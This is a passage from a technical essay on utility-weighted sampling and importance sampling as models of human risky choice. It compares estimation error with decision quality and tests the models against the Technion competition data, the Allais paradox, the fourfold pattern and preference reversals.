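The many-sample optimum sets θ to one half, which gives the rare outcome a weight of 1/3 and the common outcome a weight of 5/3. With two samples, both are the common outcome with probability 1/4, giving an estimate of 0 and a squared error of 1/36. With probability 1/2, there is one sample of each, and the estimate is (1/3)/(1/3 + 5/3) = 1/6, which is exactly right. With probability 1/4, both are the rare outcome, giving an estimate of 1 and a squared error of 25/36. The mean squared error is therefore 0.181. Representative sampling has a mean squared error of (5/36)/2 = 0.069, less than half as much.

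The same calculation for other numbers of samples gives the following errors. The last column shows the 2018 formula's θ in brackets.

| Samples | Representative sampling | Many-sample optimum | 2018 formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.139 | 0.361 | 0.267 (36%) |
| 2 | 0.069 | 0.181 | 0.111 (37%) |
| 4 | 0.0347 | 0.0587 | 0.0378 (39%) |
| 5 | 0.0278 | 0.0389 | 0.0270 (39%) |
| 7 | 0.0198 | 0.0213 | 0.0167 (40%) |
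| 8 | 0.0174 | 0.0171 | 0.0140 (40%) |
| 10 | 0.0139 | 0.0121 | 0.0105 (41%) |

The many-sample optimum is less accurate than representative sampling when the decision-maker draws fewer than eight samples. Most of the error comes from sets of samples that contain only the rare outcome, which account for 96% of it with two samples. The weights cancel whenever every sample is the same outcome, as they do with a single sample. Oversampling the rare outcome makes it more likely that every sample is that outcome, which is further from the mean than the common one.

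The 2018 formula does better than the many-sample optimum in every row, and with five or more samples it also does better than representative sampling. With ten samples, its error is within 3% of the lowest that any value of θ can achieve. With four or fewer, it does worse than representative sampling, even though it was introduced for very small samples and Nobandegani and colleagues use two in their simulations.

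The 2018 formula's advantage over the many-sample optimum also depends on the unit. The table assumes that the outcomes are one unit apart. In Lieder and colleagues' version of Russian roulette, they are a billion units apart, so the formula is practically the same as p·|d| there and has the errors in the third column. With one sample, the version that corrects for units draws the rare outcome 38% of the time on any scale, and its error in this gamble is 0.282, about twice that of representative sampling.

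### The best way to use a single sample

With one sample, we can find the exact optimum for any gamble. The estimate is the utility of the sampled outcome, so the mean squared error is

Σ q(o) · (u(o) − EU)²

This is an average of the squared distances from the expected utility, and the decision-maker minimizes it by always imagining the outcome nearest the mean. Extreme outcomes then never come to mind, which is the opposite of utility-weighted sampling.

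In the three-outcome gamble, getting nothing is the outcome closest to the expected utility of 1, and always imagining it gives an error of 1. The error is 109 for representative sampling, about 2,850 for the 2018 formula and about 3,230 for the many-sample optimum. Both formulas do so badly because they sample the loss of 100 about three times in ten, and with only one sample there is no way to correct for that.

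In the two-outcome gamble, a decision-maker who never imagines the rare outcome has an error of 1/36, or 0.028, however many samples they draw. With up to four samples, no other value of θ gives a lower error. With five, imagining the rare outcome about 28% of the time reduces the error to 0.024, and the best proportion then rises towards one half as the number of samples increases.

The 2018 formula therefore does not minimize mean squared error when samples are few, and it shifts only slightly toward the distribution that does. But minimizing this error does not reliably lead to good decisions. In Russian roulette, the utility of surviving is closer to the expected utility than the utility of dying is, so a player who followed the one-sample optimum would always imagine surviving and always pull the trigger.

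Minimising the error is the wrong goal in this case. An estimate of 1 differs from the true expected utility by about 167 million and an estimate of −1 billion by about 833 million, yet only the second leads to the right decision. The error does limit how much utility can be lost through a bad choice, but that limit is too loose to be useful when every available estimate is wrong by more than 100 million.

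### How many samples are enough

Whether people draw enough samples for p·|d| to be a good distribution depends on what counts as enough, which statisticians have revised in the last decade. The traditional method is to calculate how many samples bring the variance down to an acceptable level. But a few rare, huge weights can make the variance enormous even when nearly every set of samples gives a good answer. The motivating example in *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) is the computer scientist Donald Knuth's estimate of the number of paths across a 10-by-10 grid that never cross themselves. He used a form of importance sampling and got about 1.6 × 10²⁴. The running estimate fluctuated so much that he doubted it, but an exact count later showed that it was surprisingly accurate.

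Chatterjee and Diaconis therefore ask how many samples make a large error unlikely. Their answer is roughly e^L, where L is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the sampling distribution departs from the true one:

L = Σ p(o) · log( p(o)/q(o) )

The threshold is sharp when log(p/q) stays close to its average, as it often does in large problems. A similar result holds for the self-normalised estimate. For the three-outcome gamble under the many-sample optimum, e^L is about 1.8, but this does not by itself show that two samples are enough.

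The theorem does not support that reading, because it gives only a rough scale for how many samples are needed. Even when q equals p and e^L is 1, it requires 20⁸, or 25.6 billion, samples to guarantee a 90% chance that the error stays below about a tenth of the utilities' root mean square. An elementary inequality gives the same guarantee for representative sampling with about 900 samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to find the best error bounds. A tenth of the root mean square can also be a large error. For the ride without a helmet, the root mean square is about a million, so a tenth of it is about 100,000, while the expected utility is only about −1,000.

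For rare events they use a stricter standard, which requires the error in the estimated probability to be small relative to the true probability. If the event is a single outcome, their threshold for the number of samples is 1/q, where q is the probability of sampling that outcome. Representative sampling therefore needs on the order of a million samples to estimate the chance of a one-in-a-million disaster, while someone who imagines the disaster in half of their samples needs on the order of two.

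This theorem also leaves a gap between too few samples and enough. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, close it with an exact condition. The estimate becomes accurate if and only if the ratio of the event's true conditional distribution to the sampling distribution, at a typical point within the event, becomes negligible compared with the number of samples. For a single outcome, s must be large compared with 1/q. The paper also studies a bell-shaped distribution whose extreme tail is the rare event. Plain sampling needs far more than 1/p samples, but with the best bell-shaped sampling distribution, any steadily growing number is enough, however rare the event becomes.

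Beh and colleagues conjecture that once there are enough samples for both methods to work, plain sampling may converge faster than oversampling because its weights are never extreme. They base this on the behaviour of the weights' higher moments and have not proved it.

### Two ways for a self-normalised estimate to fail

The rare-event results above all concern the ordinary estimate, which divides by the number of samples. A self-normalised estimate can have errors in its denominator as well as its numerator. *Generalizing Self-Normalized Importance Sampling with Couplings* (Branchini and Elvira, 2024) separates these two sources of error for a given set of utilities.

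One requirement depends on how far q is from the many-sample optimum, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If q is the optimum, the divergence is zero and e to that power is 1, so this part of the requirement is at its minimum. This justifies p·|d| without relying on variance. The other requirement is that the average weight should rarely fall below half its expected value, since dividing by a number that is too small magnifies errors in the numerator. In the two-outcome gamble with θ at one half and up to eight samples, the average weight falls that low only if every sample is the rare outcome. These same sets of samples make the many-sample optimum so inaccurate in the table.

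The divergence can be misleading when log(p/q) or its equivalent varies widely. If we treat every outcome other than the disaster as worth zero, Branchini and Elvira's threshold for the motorcyclist who samples representatively is 500 samples, but that many samples would miss the disaster 99.95% of the time. Their bounds allow for this by adding a margin to the threshold, and the margin matters more than the threshold in a gamble with one catastrophe and one ordinary outcome.

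Block and Shetty (2026), in *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence*, derive a similar two-part requirement with a different method. They cap the weights at a level M, average the capped weights under the true distribution and divide by M. The number of samples needed depends on how large M must be to make this ratio small. The self-normalised estimate must meet this requirement both with the outcomes weighted by their utilities, which must be positive and bounded, and without that weighting. Block and Shetty suggest choosing the sampling distribution by this measure instead of by minimising the variance. Their results hold only up to unspecified constants, so they show how the required number of samples grows but not whether three are enough.

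Block and Shetty also prove that drawing one approximately representative outcome takes fewer samples than estimating an average. If the weights are bounded, the number of samples needed grows with the logarithm of the desired accuracy for a draw, but with its square for an average. A mind that oversampled extreme outcomes could therefore draw an approximately representative outcome with fewer samples than it would need to estimate the expected utility.

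Some recent work is more favourable to using the variance. *Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) gives necessary and sufficient sample sizes for bounded utilities in terms of Σ p²/q, which is closely tied to the variance of the weights. In the two-outcome gamble with θ at one half, this sum equals 1.44, so by the usual rule of thumb ten samples are worth about seven representative ones. The figure makes oversampling look purely harmful because it does not depend on which utilities the decision-maker is averaging. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) compare the variance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence for rare events in systems with a little random noise. As the noise shrinks, the two give the same growth rates for the number of samples and differ only in constants and in the assumptions they need. Li, Reimann and colleagues also warn that a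 badly chosen sampling distribution can do worse than plain sampling.

### Accuracy with too few samples

Most of this theory describes what happens once there are enough samples. Choi and Glynn (2025), in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*, study what happens when there are too few, which is more relevant to someone who imagines three outcomes. They let the number of samples grow as the event becomes rarer, but too slowly for the estimate of its probability to converge. If the sampling distribution is poorly chosen, the estimate either stays at zero or settles on the probability of a smaller event contained in the one of interest. The samples may also vary so little that they don't reveal the error.

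Choi and Glynn conclude that the better of two estimators can depend on the computing budget and on how much accuracy the user wants. In the two-outcome gamble, for example, the ranking changes at five samples and again at eight. The ranking also changes with the measure of accuracy, and the motorcyclist example shows how much.

If every outcome except the disaster is again worth zero, the many-sample optimum samples the disaster half the time. Under the approximate formula, its mean squared error is about 250,000 times smaller than that of representative sampling. The exact calculation for ten samples shows that its error is almost 10,000 times larger, and it does not become more accurate than representative sampling until 25 samples. Nearly all of its error at ten samples comes from the one-in-1,024 chance that every sample is the disaster, which gives an estimate of −1 billion.

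The ten samples include both outcomes in 99.8% of cases, and the estimate then lies between about −111 and −9,000. The true value is −1,000. Representative sampling has the smaller mean squared error, but its estimate is almost always zero.

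## Turning the estimate into a choice

Both models are designed to estimate expected utility accurately. Lieder and colleagues justify this goal on the grounds that a wrong choice can lose no more utility than the error in the estimate behind it. Even so, a more accurate estimate does not always lead to a better choice, as the motorcyclist's case showed.

### What the bound establishes

The bound is easy to prove for a single action that someone can take or decline. Suppose the action's true expected utility is −10 and the decision-maker takes it anyway. The estimate must have been at least zero, so it was wrong by at least 10, and the decision-maker loses exactly 10 in expected utility by not declining. Over many such decisions, the average loss is at most the square root of the mean squared error. If the decision-maker estimates two actions separately, the two errors can add up. For example,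 if the estimate for the worse action is 5 too high and the estimate for the better one is 5 too low, the actions can look equally good even though their utilities differ by 10.

Making the error small enough therefore makes the loss as small as the decision-maker likes. But we can't use the bound to rank two ways of sampling that both leave large errors, because either loss may be far below its limit. Russian roulette with one sample shows how badly a ranking by error can disagree with a ranking by loss. In this example, utility-weighted sampling uses zero as its reference value.

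| How the player samples | Mean squared error | Chance of playing | Average utility lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagines only survival | 2.8 × 10¹⁶ | 100% | 167 million |
| Representative sampling | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 83% | 139 million |
| Utility-weighted sampling | 6.9 × 10¹⁷ | 5 in a billion | 0.8 |

The method with the largest error makes the best decisions, and the one with the smallest error makes the worst. For utility-weighted sampling, the bound on average loss is 833 million, a billion times the actual loss.

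Friedman (1997), in *On Bias, Variance, 0/1—Loss, and the Curse-of-Dimensionality*, explained the same mismatch in a different problem. A statistician estimates the probability that a case belongs to some class, and predicts that it does if the estimate is above one half. Reducing either the bias or the variance always lowers the squared error, but the number of wrong predictions depends on which side of the threshold the estimates fall. Lower variance makes mistakes rarer if the average estimate is on the correct side, and more common if it is on the wrong side. When the average is on the correct side, a bias that pushes it further from the threshold does no harm.

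The roulette players are extreme cases of this. If a player imagines only survival, their estimate has no variance and is always on the wrong side of zero. The utility-weighted estimate has a huge bias but is almost always on the correct side. Friedman used this argument to explain why some crude classification methods with very poor probability estimates often make fewer mistakes than sophisticated ones.

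Choosing the better option can also take fewer samples than estimating its value. *Selecting the best system and multi-armed bandits* (Glynn and Juneja, 2015) analyzes drawing n representative samples from each option and picking the option with the higher average. Unless very large payoffs are too common, the chance of picking the wrong option falls exponentially with n, while the typical error in each average shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. But an exponential fall can still be very slow. The motorcyclist's chance of never sampling the disaster also falls exponentially, but by only a millionth with each sample.

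Glynn and Juneja also prove that if payoffs have no upper limit, any procedure that guarantees a low error rate for every set of options needs an infinite number of samples on average. Adding a tiny chance of a large enough prize can make the worse option the better one, yet the samples will almost certainly look the same. A finite number of samples on average can be enough if the decision-maker knows a suitable limit on how large or how common extreme payoffs can be. Some of what a person needs to know about extreme outcomes must therefore come from a source other than representative samples.

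### Choosing between two options by counting

A choice between two options depends only on the difference between their utilities. Let Δ = u(o₁) − u(o₂), where o₁ and o₂ are the outcomes of the two options in the same imagined situation. The first option has the higher expected utility if E[Δ], the average of Δ, is above zero.

Lieder and colleagues apply utility-weighted sampling to these differences. Before thinking about the options, the decision-maker has no reason to expect either to be better, so the reference value is zero and pairs of outcomes come to mind with probability

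q(o₁, o₂) ∝ p(o₁, o₂) · |Δ|

The self-normalised estimate then reduces to a count:

1. The importance weight of a pair, p/q, is proportional to 1/|Δ|.
2. The weighted difference is therefore proportional to Δ/|Δ|, which is +1 if the first option does better in that pair and −1 if the second does.
3. The estimate of E[Δ] is the number of pairs that favour the first option, minus the number that favour the second, divided by the sum of 1/|Δ| over the sampled pairs.
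4. That sum is always positive, so the sign of the estimate depends only on the count.

The decision-maker can therefore ignore the weights and choose the option that does better in more of the imagined pairs, tossing a coin to break ties. In their slides, Lieder and colleagues give the example of choosing between a shirt and a jacket. Someone imagines rain, sunshine and wind, notices that the jacket is better in two of the three, and wears it. Getting soaked counts no more than feeling slightly warm, but it is more likely to come to mind. Situations in which both options are equally good never come to mind, but they could not affect the choice anyway.

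The rule can be justified without any approximation. Let G be the average advantage of the first option, counting zero whenever it has none, and let L be the same average for the second option. Then E[Δ] = G − L and E|Δ| = G + L. The probability that a single sample favours the first option is the share of the sampling distribution on pairs where Δ is positive:

P(first option) = G / (G + L) = 1/2 + E[Δ] / (2·E|Δ|)

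This exceeds one half exactly when E[Δ] is above zero, so one sample is more likely to favour the option with the higher expected utility. A majority of three samples is more reliable than one sample, and a majority of five is more reliable still. A second sample does not improve accuracy, because it either agrees with the first or produces a tie, and the coin toss then leaves the overall chance of being right unchanged.

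Weighting pairs by another function of the size of the difference would lose this guarantee. Suppose the first option is better by x with probability p₁ and the second is better by y with probability p₂. If pairs come to mind in proportion to p·g(|Δ|), a long count favors the first option when p₁·g(x) > p₂·g(y), whereas expected utility favors it when p₁·x > p₂·y. The two conditions agree for all probabilities only if g is proportional to the size of the difference.

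The formula also limits the loss regardless of how accurate the estimate is. With one sample, the average loss is the absolute value of E[Δ] times the chance of a wrong choice, and this product never exceeds one eighth of E|Δ|.

### Two worked examples

Lieder and colleagues work through a choice between a sure $1 and a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. The ticket is worth $9 on average. If each dollar is worth one unit of utility, winning is 98 better than the sure dollar and losing is 2 worse. Multiplying by the probabilities gives 0.1 × 98 = 9.8 for winning and 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for losing. Winning therefore comes to mind 9.8/11.6 = 84.5% of the time, although it happens only 10% of the time. (The main text of the preprint says 86%, but its probability of imagining two wins in a row, 71.4%, implies 84.5%.)

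The table compares the counting rule with representative sampling, where the decision-maker averages the sampled differences and takes the ticket if the average is positive.

| Samples | Chance of taking the ticket, counting rule | Chance of taking the ticket, representative sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.5% | 10% |
| 2 | 84.5% | 19% |
| 3 | 93.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 97.1% | 41% |

Representative sampling would need 18 samples to choose as well as the counting rule does with one. As in Russian roulette, the method that makes better choices gives a less accurate estimate. The true difference is 8, but the estimate from a single sample is either 98 or −2. The mean squared error is about 6,860 for utility-weighted sampling and 900 for representative sampling.

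The rule is much less decisive when two options are nearly equal in value. Lieder and colleagues also describe a choice between a ticket with a 1% chance of $1,000 that otherwise loses $1, and a ticket with a 10% chance of $1,000 that otherwise loses $100. In their example, someone imagines four pairs of outcomes, finds the first ticket better in three of them, and takes it. The second ticket is worth more on average, at $10 against $9.01. If the tickets win or lose independently, a single sample favours the first ticket 49.75% of the time, so the choice is almost random. Choosing the better ticket nine times out of ten would take about 65,000 samples. That effort would be wasted, since the wrong choice costs only 99 cents on average.

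Lieder and colleagues use the counting rule for choices between gambles with stated odds. For choices learned from experience, they use the version of the model that estimates one action at a time. The two versions favour different outcomes because the first depends on the gap between the two options and the second on an outcome's distance from a reference value.

The mechanism proposed for the single-action version, stronger memories of extreme experiences, does not extend easily to pairs of actions. A win of $40 is $20 better than a sure $20 but no better than a sure $40, so its importance depends on the alternative, which the person may never have seen before. For stated gambles, Lieder and colleagues suggest that large differences between the displayed payoffs might attract attention and so come to mind more often. This is plausible for two short gambles on a screen, but it's harder to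 see how it would work for a choice between two jobs, where the person has to imagine the outcomes before noticing how much they differ.

### Statistical methods that sample for the decision

Statisticians and computer scientists have also looked for samples that lead to good decisions. Abbasnejad, Domke and Sanner (2015), in *Loss-Calibrated Monte Carlo Action Selection*, start from regret, the difference in expected utility between the best action and the chosen one. With two actions, the average regret is the difference between their expected utilities times the probability of choosing the wrong one, so minimising one minimises the other. With more actions, the average regret is at least the probability of choosing a wrong action times the gap between the best and second-best actions, and at most that probability times the gap between the best and worst.

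The probability of a wrong choice is itself hard to minimise, so Abbasnejad and colleagues put an upper limit on it that depends on the variance of the estimated differences between actions. The sampling distribution that minimises the total variance is

q(θ) ∝ p(θ) · √( Σ (u(θ, a) − u(θ, a′))² )

where θ is a state of the world and the sum runs over all pairs of actions a and a′. With two actions this is p·|Δ|, the distribution that Lieder and colleagues use. The formula extends the idea to three or more actions, but the shortcut of counting does not, because the weights no longer cancel the sizes of the differences.

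This derivation uses the ordinary estimate, which divides by the number of samples. Because that estimate is unbiased, p·|Δ| also minimises its mean squared error, so accuracy no longer conflicts with choice. In Russian roulette, a player who imagined death and used the ordinary formula would estimate the expected utility at −166,666,667.5, less than two units from the truth. The self-normalised formula would give −1 billion for the same imagined death. Both estimates have the correct sign. The large error in the roulette table therefore comes from the self-normalised formula, not from imagining the wrong outcome. However, the ordinary formula requires the average absolute utility, which the player does not know.

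The upper limit is still loose. For the $99 ticket with one sample, even its tightest version is 52%, while the true chance of a wrong choice is 15.5%. Abbasnejad and colleagues therefore tested their method in simulations as well. In one, a controller had to decide whether to leave a power-plant generator on without knowing its exact temperature. Sampling from q found the better action with far fewer samples than sampling from p. With temperatures at 100 points in the plant, 200 samples sometimes led to the better action when drawn from q but never when drawn from p. Sampling from q is difficult, however, and the method they used produces samples that depend on one another, although the derivation assumes independent samples.

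The counting rule can be used without knowing which option is better, but the options themselves must be known. *Stochastic Optimization with Optimal Importance Sampling* (2025) considers decisions that someone has to search for, such as the best setting of a system in which failures are rare. A good sampling distribution then depends on the decision, and finding a good decision depends on having informative samples. Other researchers ask how to divide a fixed number of samples among the options. Li and Gao (2022), in *Convergence Rate Analysis for Optimal Computing Budget Allocation Algorithms*, show that two popular methods reach the best possible rate of improvement, both in the probability of choosing correctly and in the expected loss from choosing wrongly. Utility-weighted sampling instead determines which of an option's outcomes to sample.

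Adapting a forecast to a decision can make the forecast more accurate, rather than exaggerate the outcomes with large losses. Raeth and Ludwig (2026), in *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models*, trained forecasting programs that produce samples of what might happen. The usual training score rewards accuracy where data are plentiful, regardless of the losses mistakes cause. In an artificial task, a program trained on this score gave too little weight to a group of outcomes that carried large losses and made up 40% of cases. Adding a penalty for losses from acting on the forecast moved the group's share towards 40%. When trained on the penalty alone, the program still recommended good actions, but its forecasts degenerated, since many wrong forecasts lead to the same action as the right one.

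### Adding noise to the utilities

To apply their model to people, Lieder and colleagues need a utility for each sum of money. In 2014, Lieder and colleagues used curves adapted from prospect theory, raising gains to the power 0.85 and the size of losses to the power 0.95. The 2018 version instead divides each outcome by the range of outcomes in the current situation and adds random noise:

u(o) = o / (o_max − o_min) + ε

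Here ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The justification is a proposal by the neuroscientists Christopher Summerfield and Konstantinos Tsetsos that the brain adapts its neurons' limited range of firing rates to the values it currently has to represent. The basic model has two adjustable parameters, σ and the number of samples.

Dividing by the range doesn't change any choices by itself, because multiplying every difference by the same positive number leaves both the sampling probabilities and the count unchanged. It matters because it determines how large the noise is relative to the differences. A $1 difference is a hundredth of the range when outcomes span $100 and a thousandth when they span $1,000, so noise is more likely to obscure it in the second case.

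The noise can reverse the sign of a difference, and it is far more likely to do so when the difference is small. In the choice between the $99 ticket and a sure dollar, the scaled differences are 0.98 for winning and −0.02 for losing. With σ = 0.17, the value in Lieder and colleagues' worked examples, noise turns an imagined loss into a point in favour of the ticket about 45% of the time but almost never reverses an imagined win. If the noise affects only the count, the chance of taking the ticket after one sample rises from 84.5% to 91.5%.

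Noise happens to help in that example, but it also removes the guarantee that the counting rule favours the better option. Suppose someone can choose between a 1% chance of $100 and a sure $2. The gamble's expected value is only $1, and without noise the rule selects it 33% of the time after one sample. The scaled differences are again 0.98 and −0.02, so noise raises this to 63%. With noise, the count favours the gamble on average, so more samples make the mistake more likely, and after ten samples the rule selects the gamble 80% of the time. Lieder and colleagues derive a similar prediction for choices between a gamble and its expected value, where thinking longer should make people's attitudes to risk less consistent.

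The size of this effect depends on where the noise enters. If noise changes the differences before the sampling rule takes their absolute values, it also changes the average sampling frequencies, although Lieder and colleagues state that it leaves them unchanged. A difference of −0.02 with this much noise has an average absolute value of about 0.14, so the common outcome would come to mind far more often than without noise. If the same noisy difference determined both the sampling and the count, a person with one sample would choose the 1% gamble about 52% of the time instead of 63%.

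Noise can also justify a bias. In *Perceiving Prospects Properly*, Steiner and Stewart (2016) point out that an agent who evaluates options with unbiased noise will on average overvalue the one it chooses, since an option often looks best partly because noise inflated its value. They show that the best way of perceiving gambles corrects for this by overweighting small probabilities and underweighting large ones. Their correction gives extra weight to rare outcomes, whereas utility-weighted sampling favours outcomes that make a large difference to the choice, whether or not they are rare.

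## Testing the models on gambles with stated odds

When researchers state a gamble's odds, they know exactly which probabilities and payoffs the participant is given, so they can calculate what each model predicts. It is less obvious why participants would sample at all, since they could calculate the expected value with a little arithmetic. Lieder and colleagues argue that such problems are very rare outside the laboratory, and that people probably handle them with the strategies they use for everyday choices, especially when the stakes are small or hypothetical. Lieder and colleagues model these choices with the counting rule and noisy utilities.

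### The Technion competition

Their largest test uses data from a prediction contest named after the Technion, an Israeli university. *A Choice Prediction Competition* (Erev, Ert and colleagues, 2010) describes three such contests, one of which used stated odds. In each problem, participants chose between a sure payoff and a gamble with one higher and one lower payoff. The organisers published people's choices in one set of problems and challenged other researchers to predict those in a second set. According to *1st Choice Prediction Competition*, fourteen teams took part, and the organisers drew both sets of problems at random from the same distribution and recruited participants from the same pool.

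Lieder and colleagues tested their model on the same data after the contest. They fitted three parameters to the first set of problems: ten samples per decision, noise with a standard deviation of 0.17 (as a fraction of the range of payoffs), and a 7% share of random choices to cover slips, wandering attention and other strategies. They kept these values fixed and predicted how many people would take the gamble in each of the 60 problems in the second set.

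On average, the model took the gamble 48.9% of the time and people took it 46.8% of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But the model's predictions for individual problems were too close to 50%. In problems where most people took the gamble, an average of 79% took it, while the model predicted 66%. In problems where most people declined, the figures were 22% and 36%. The random choices explain only about one percentage point of each gap, so the rest must come from the sampling and the noise.

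The table compares the model with four others. The mean squared deviation is the average squared gap between the predicted and observed shares of people taking the gamble, and its square root gives a typical error.

| Model | Mean squared deviation | Typical error, in percentage points | Agreement with people's preference | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic prospect theory | 0.0116 | 11 | not given | 0.92 |
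| Haruvy's regression, the contest winner | 0.0126 | 11 | not given | 0.92 |
| Utility-weighted sampling | 0.0266 | 16 | 87% | 0.88 |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 0.0837 | 29 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.1437 | 38 | 81% | 0.65 |

Cumulative prospect theory is Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 revision of prospect theory, and the priority heuristic is a rule for comparing gambles on one feature at a time. Cumulative prospect theory identifies the more popular option more often than utility-weighted sampling does, but its score is three times as bad. In its original form, it predicts which option a person will take, not how often, so every prediction is 0% or 100%. Even if such a theory picked the majority's choice in all 60 problems, it would score above 0.04, because about a fifth of people choose the other option. Much of the advantage of utility-weighted sampling over the last two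 models in the table therefore comes from predicting percentages at all. Stochastic prospect theory also predicts percentages and is significantly more accurate than utility-weighted sampling.

Lieder and colleagues see it as a strength of their model that they derived it from first principles, whereas other researchers built the more accurate models to fit known results or left the mechanism unspecified. But Lieder and colleagues derived only the sampling distribution and the way of combining samples, and they acknowledge that their choice of a noisy utility function was "less principled". The derivation therefore deserves less credit if much of the model's success comes from the noise.

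### The Allais paradox

The noise matters most in choices that violate expected utility theory. If utility equals money and there is no noise, the proof for the counting rule implies that the rule never picks the option with the lower expected value more than half the time.

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described a pair of choices in which people seem to be influenced by a payoff that both options share. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, Lottery 1 pays $2,500 with probability 0.33, nothing with probability 0.01, and z dollars with probability 0.66. Lottery 2 pays $2,400 with probability 0.34 and z dollars with probability 0.66. Since both lotteries offer the same chance of z, its value should not affect the choice. Yet 83% of participants chose Lottery 1 when z was zero, and only 18% did when z was $2,400, which makes Lottery 2 a sure $2,400.

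Lottery 1 is worth $9 more on average in both cases, so without noise the counting rule must favour it in both. With the noise and the other values fitted to the Technion data, Lottery 1's share of choices in Lieder and colleagues' simulations was 50.4% when z was zero and 44.3% when z was $2,400. The preference reverses, but the share falls by only 6 percentage points, compared with 65 in people, and 50.4% is close to chance. Lieder and colleagues attribute the small change to the ten samples they fitted, since overweighting fades as samples accumulate. They expect fewer samples to bring the model closer to the data.

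They explain the reversal by the pair of outcomes with the largest difference. When z is $2,400, that pair is Lottery 1 paying nothing while Lottery 2 pays $2,400. It has a 1% chance of happening but makes up 42% of the samples. In the other 58%, Lottery 1 pays $2,500, and each of these samples counts as much for Lottery 1 as each of the others counts against it. Without noise, a person with one sample would therefore choose Lottery 1 58% of the time, and a person with ten samples about 69% of the time.

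The average estimate, by contrast, favours Lottery 2. With one sample and no noise, it puts Lottery 1 $953 lower, because the samples that favour Lottery 2 involve a much larger sum. Lieder and colleagues use such averages to explain the paradox. With two samples, their model values Lottery 1 at $75.54 less than Lottery 2 when z is $2,400, and at $3.25 more when z is zero. But each person acts on the sign of their own estimate, so the average does not determine how many people choose each lottery.

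Noise changes the result because it reverses small differences more often than large ones. An advantage of $100 is 4% of the $2,500 range, so the noise turns it into a disadvantage about 41% of the time, but it almost never reverses a shortfall of $2,400. Many of the samples that should count for Lottery 1 therefore count against it.

### The fourfold pattern in probability

Tversky and Kahneman also found a pattern in how people choose between a gamble and its expected value, such as between a 1% chance of $100 and $1 for sure.

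| | Low probability | High probability |
|---|---|---|
| Gains | People take the gamble | People take the sure gain |
| Losses | People take the sure loss | People take the gamble |

The two options have the same expected value, so the noise-free counting rule chooses each exactly half the time, whatever the probability of winning and however many samples the person draws. In the example, winning is $99 better than the sure dollar and losing is $1 worse. As fractions of the range, these differences are 0.99 and −0.01. Each outcome comes to mind half the time. Noise makes about 48% of the imagined losses count in favour of the gamble, but it reverses fewer than two in a billion of the imagined wins, so it shifts choices towards the gamble. For a 99% chance of $100 against $99 for sure, losing makes the large difference and winning the small one, so noise shifts choices towards the sure gain.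 Turning the gains into losses reverses both preferences.

In an appendix, Lieder and colleagues correctly state that these effects require both the noise and oversampling. Without oversampling, people would imagine outcomes at their true frequencies, and a single sample would favour the 1% gamble only about 48% of the time. Yet in the main text they describe the noisy utility function as "not critical to the simulations reported here", which can't be right for the fourfold pattern or the Allais paradox. The curved utility functions of prospect theory could not replace the noise. If each extra dollar of gain were worth less than the last, the noise-free rule would avoid gambles on gains at every probability, including the long shots that people like.

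The predicted pattern is also weak, with the simulated probability of taking the gamble ranging only from about 40% to about 60%. If noise affected only the count, a person with ten samples would take the 1% gamble about 94% of the time. The figure is close to 60% if the noise also changes which outcomes come to mind, which cuts the win's average share of the samples from a half to little more than a tenth. The noise that produces the pattern would therefore also remove much of the oversampling meant to explain it.

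Lieder and colleagues apply the same account to people who buy both lottery tickets and insurance. They simulated a decision about a $2 Powerball ticket with an expected value of $1 and a jackpot of at least $40 million. The model bought the ticket 49.7% of the time, which they attribute to over-representing the jackpot. But $2 is a twenty-millionth of the range of payoffs, too small to affect the choice given the model's noise. Someone who never thought of the jackpot would therefore buy half the time, and any influence of the jackpot would push the figure above half. The model would also buy a $20 ticket about as often as a $2 one.

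The results for insurance are mixed. When simulated customers put a value on the risk, they overestimate the expected loss about 80% of the time, and by a factor of two or more 64% of the time. But when they decide whether to buy a policy that costs 130% of the expected loss, they accept only 37% of the time. Lieder and colleagues point out that at this rate 90% of customers would accept at least one of five such offers. This assumes the five decisions are independent, in which case 97% of customers who decided by tossing a coin would also accept at least one.

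### Preference reversals

Even without noise, the model explains another inconsistency, which Lichtenstein and Slovic described in 1971. Most people put a higher price on a risky gamble than on a safer one with a similar expected value, but many of them take the safer one when asked to choose. Almost half of people's pairs of answers are inconsistent, and people rarely price the safer gamble higher but choose the risky one.

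Lieder and colleagues simulated preference reversals with an 80% chance of $1 and a 40% chance of $2, both worth 80 cents on average. The model prices each gamble separately, with zero as the reference value, and chooses between them with the counting rule. With ten samples, the simulated participants priced the risky gamble higher 67% of the time but chose the safe one 49% of the time. Their preferences reversed in 42% of cases, and 66% of these reversals were in the usual direction. About 14% of all simulated participants therefore reversed in the direction that is rare in people.

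The noise-free version does better. In it, a person pricing a gamble never thinks of the outcome worth nothing, so they price each gamble at its full prize and always price the risky one higher. When choosing, they pick each gamble half the time because the expected values are equal. This version therefore predicts that half of the participants reverse their preference, all in the usual direction.

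That success depends on a bad estimate, a price of $2 for a 40% chance of $2, which no sensible person would pay. The error comes from the shortcut of using zero as the reference value, which also makes the self-normalised estimate converge to the wrong answer. Noise makes the prices more reasonable by letting the zero outcome come to mind, but it also produces reversals in the wrong direction. The general idea, that pricing and choosing direct attention to different outcomes, does not depend on this shortcut.

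### Two samples and a tie

Sample-based expected utility seems to explain the fourfold pattern without noise. In *Over-representation of Extreme Events in Decision-Making*, Nobandegani and colleagues reproduce the pattern with two samples and the power curves from prospect theory that Lieder and colleagues used in 2014. They report that utility-weighted sampling fails with the same curves, and that changing the number of samples does not seem to help. The proof for the counting rule explains this failure, because it shows that without noise the rule can never favour the option with the lower expected utility.

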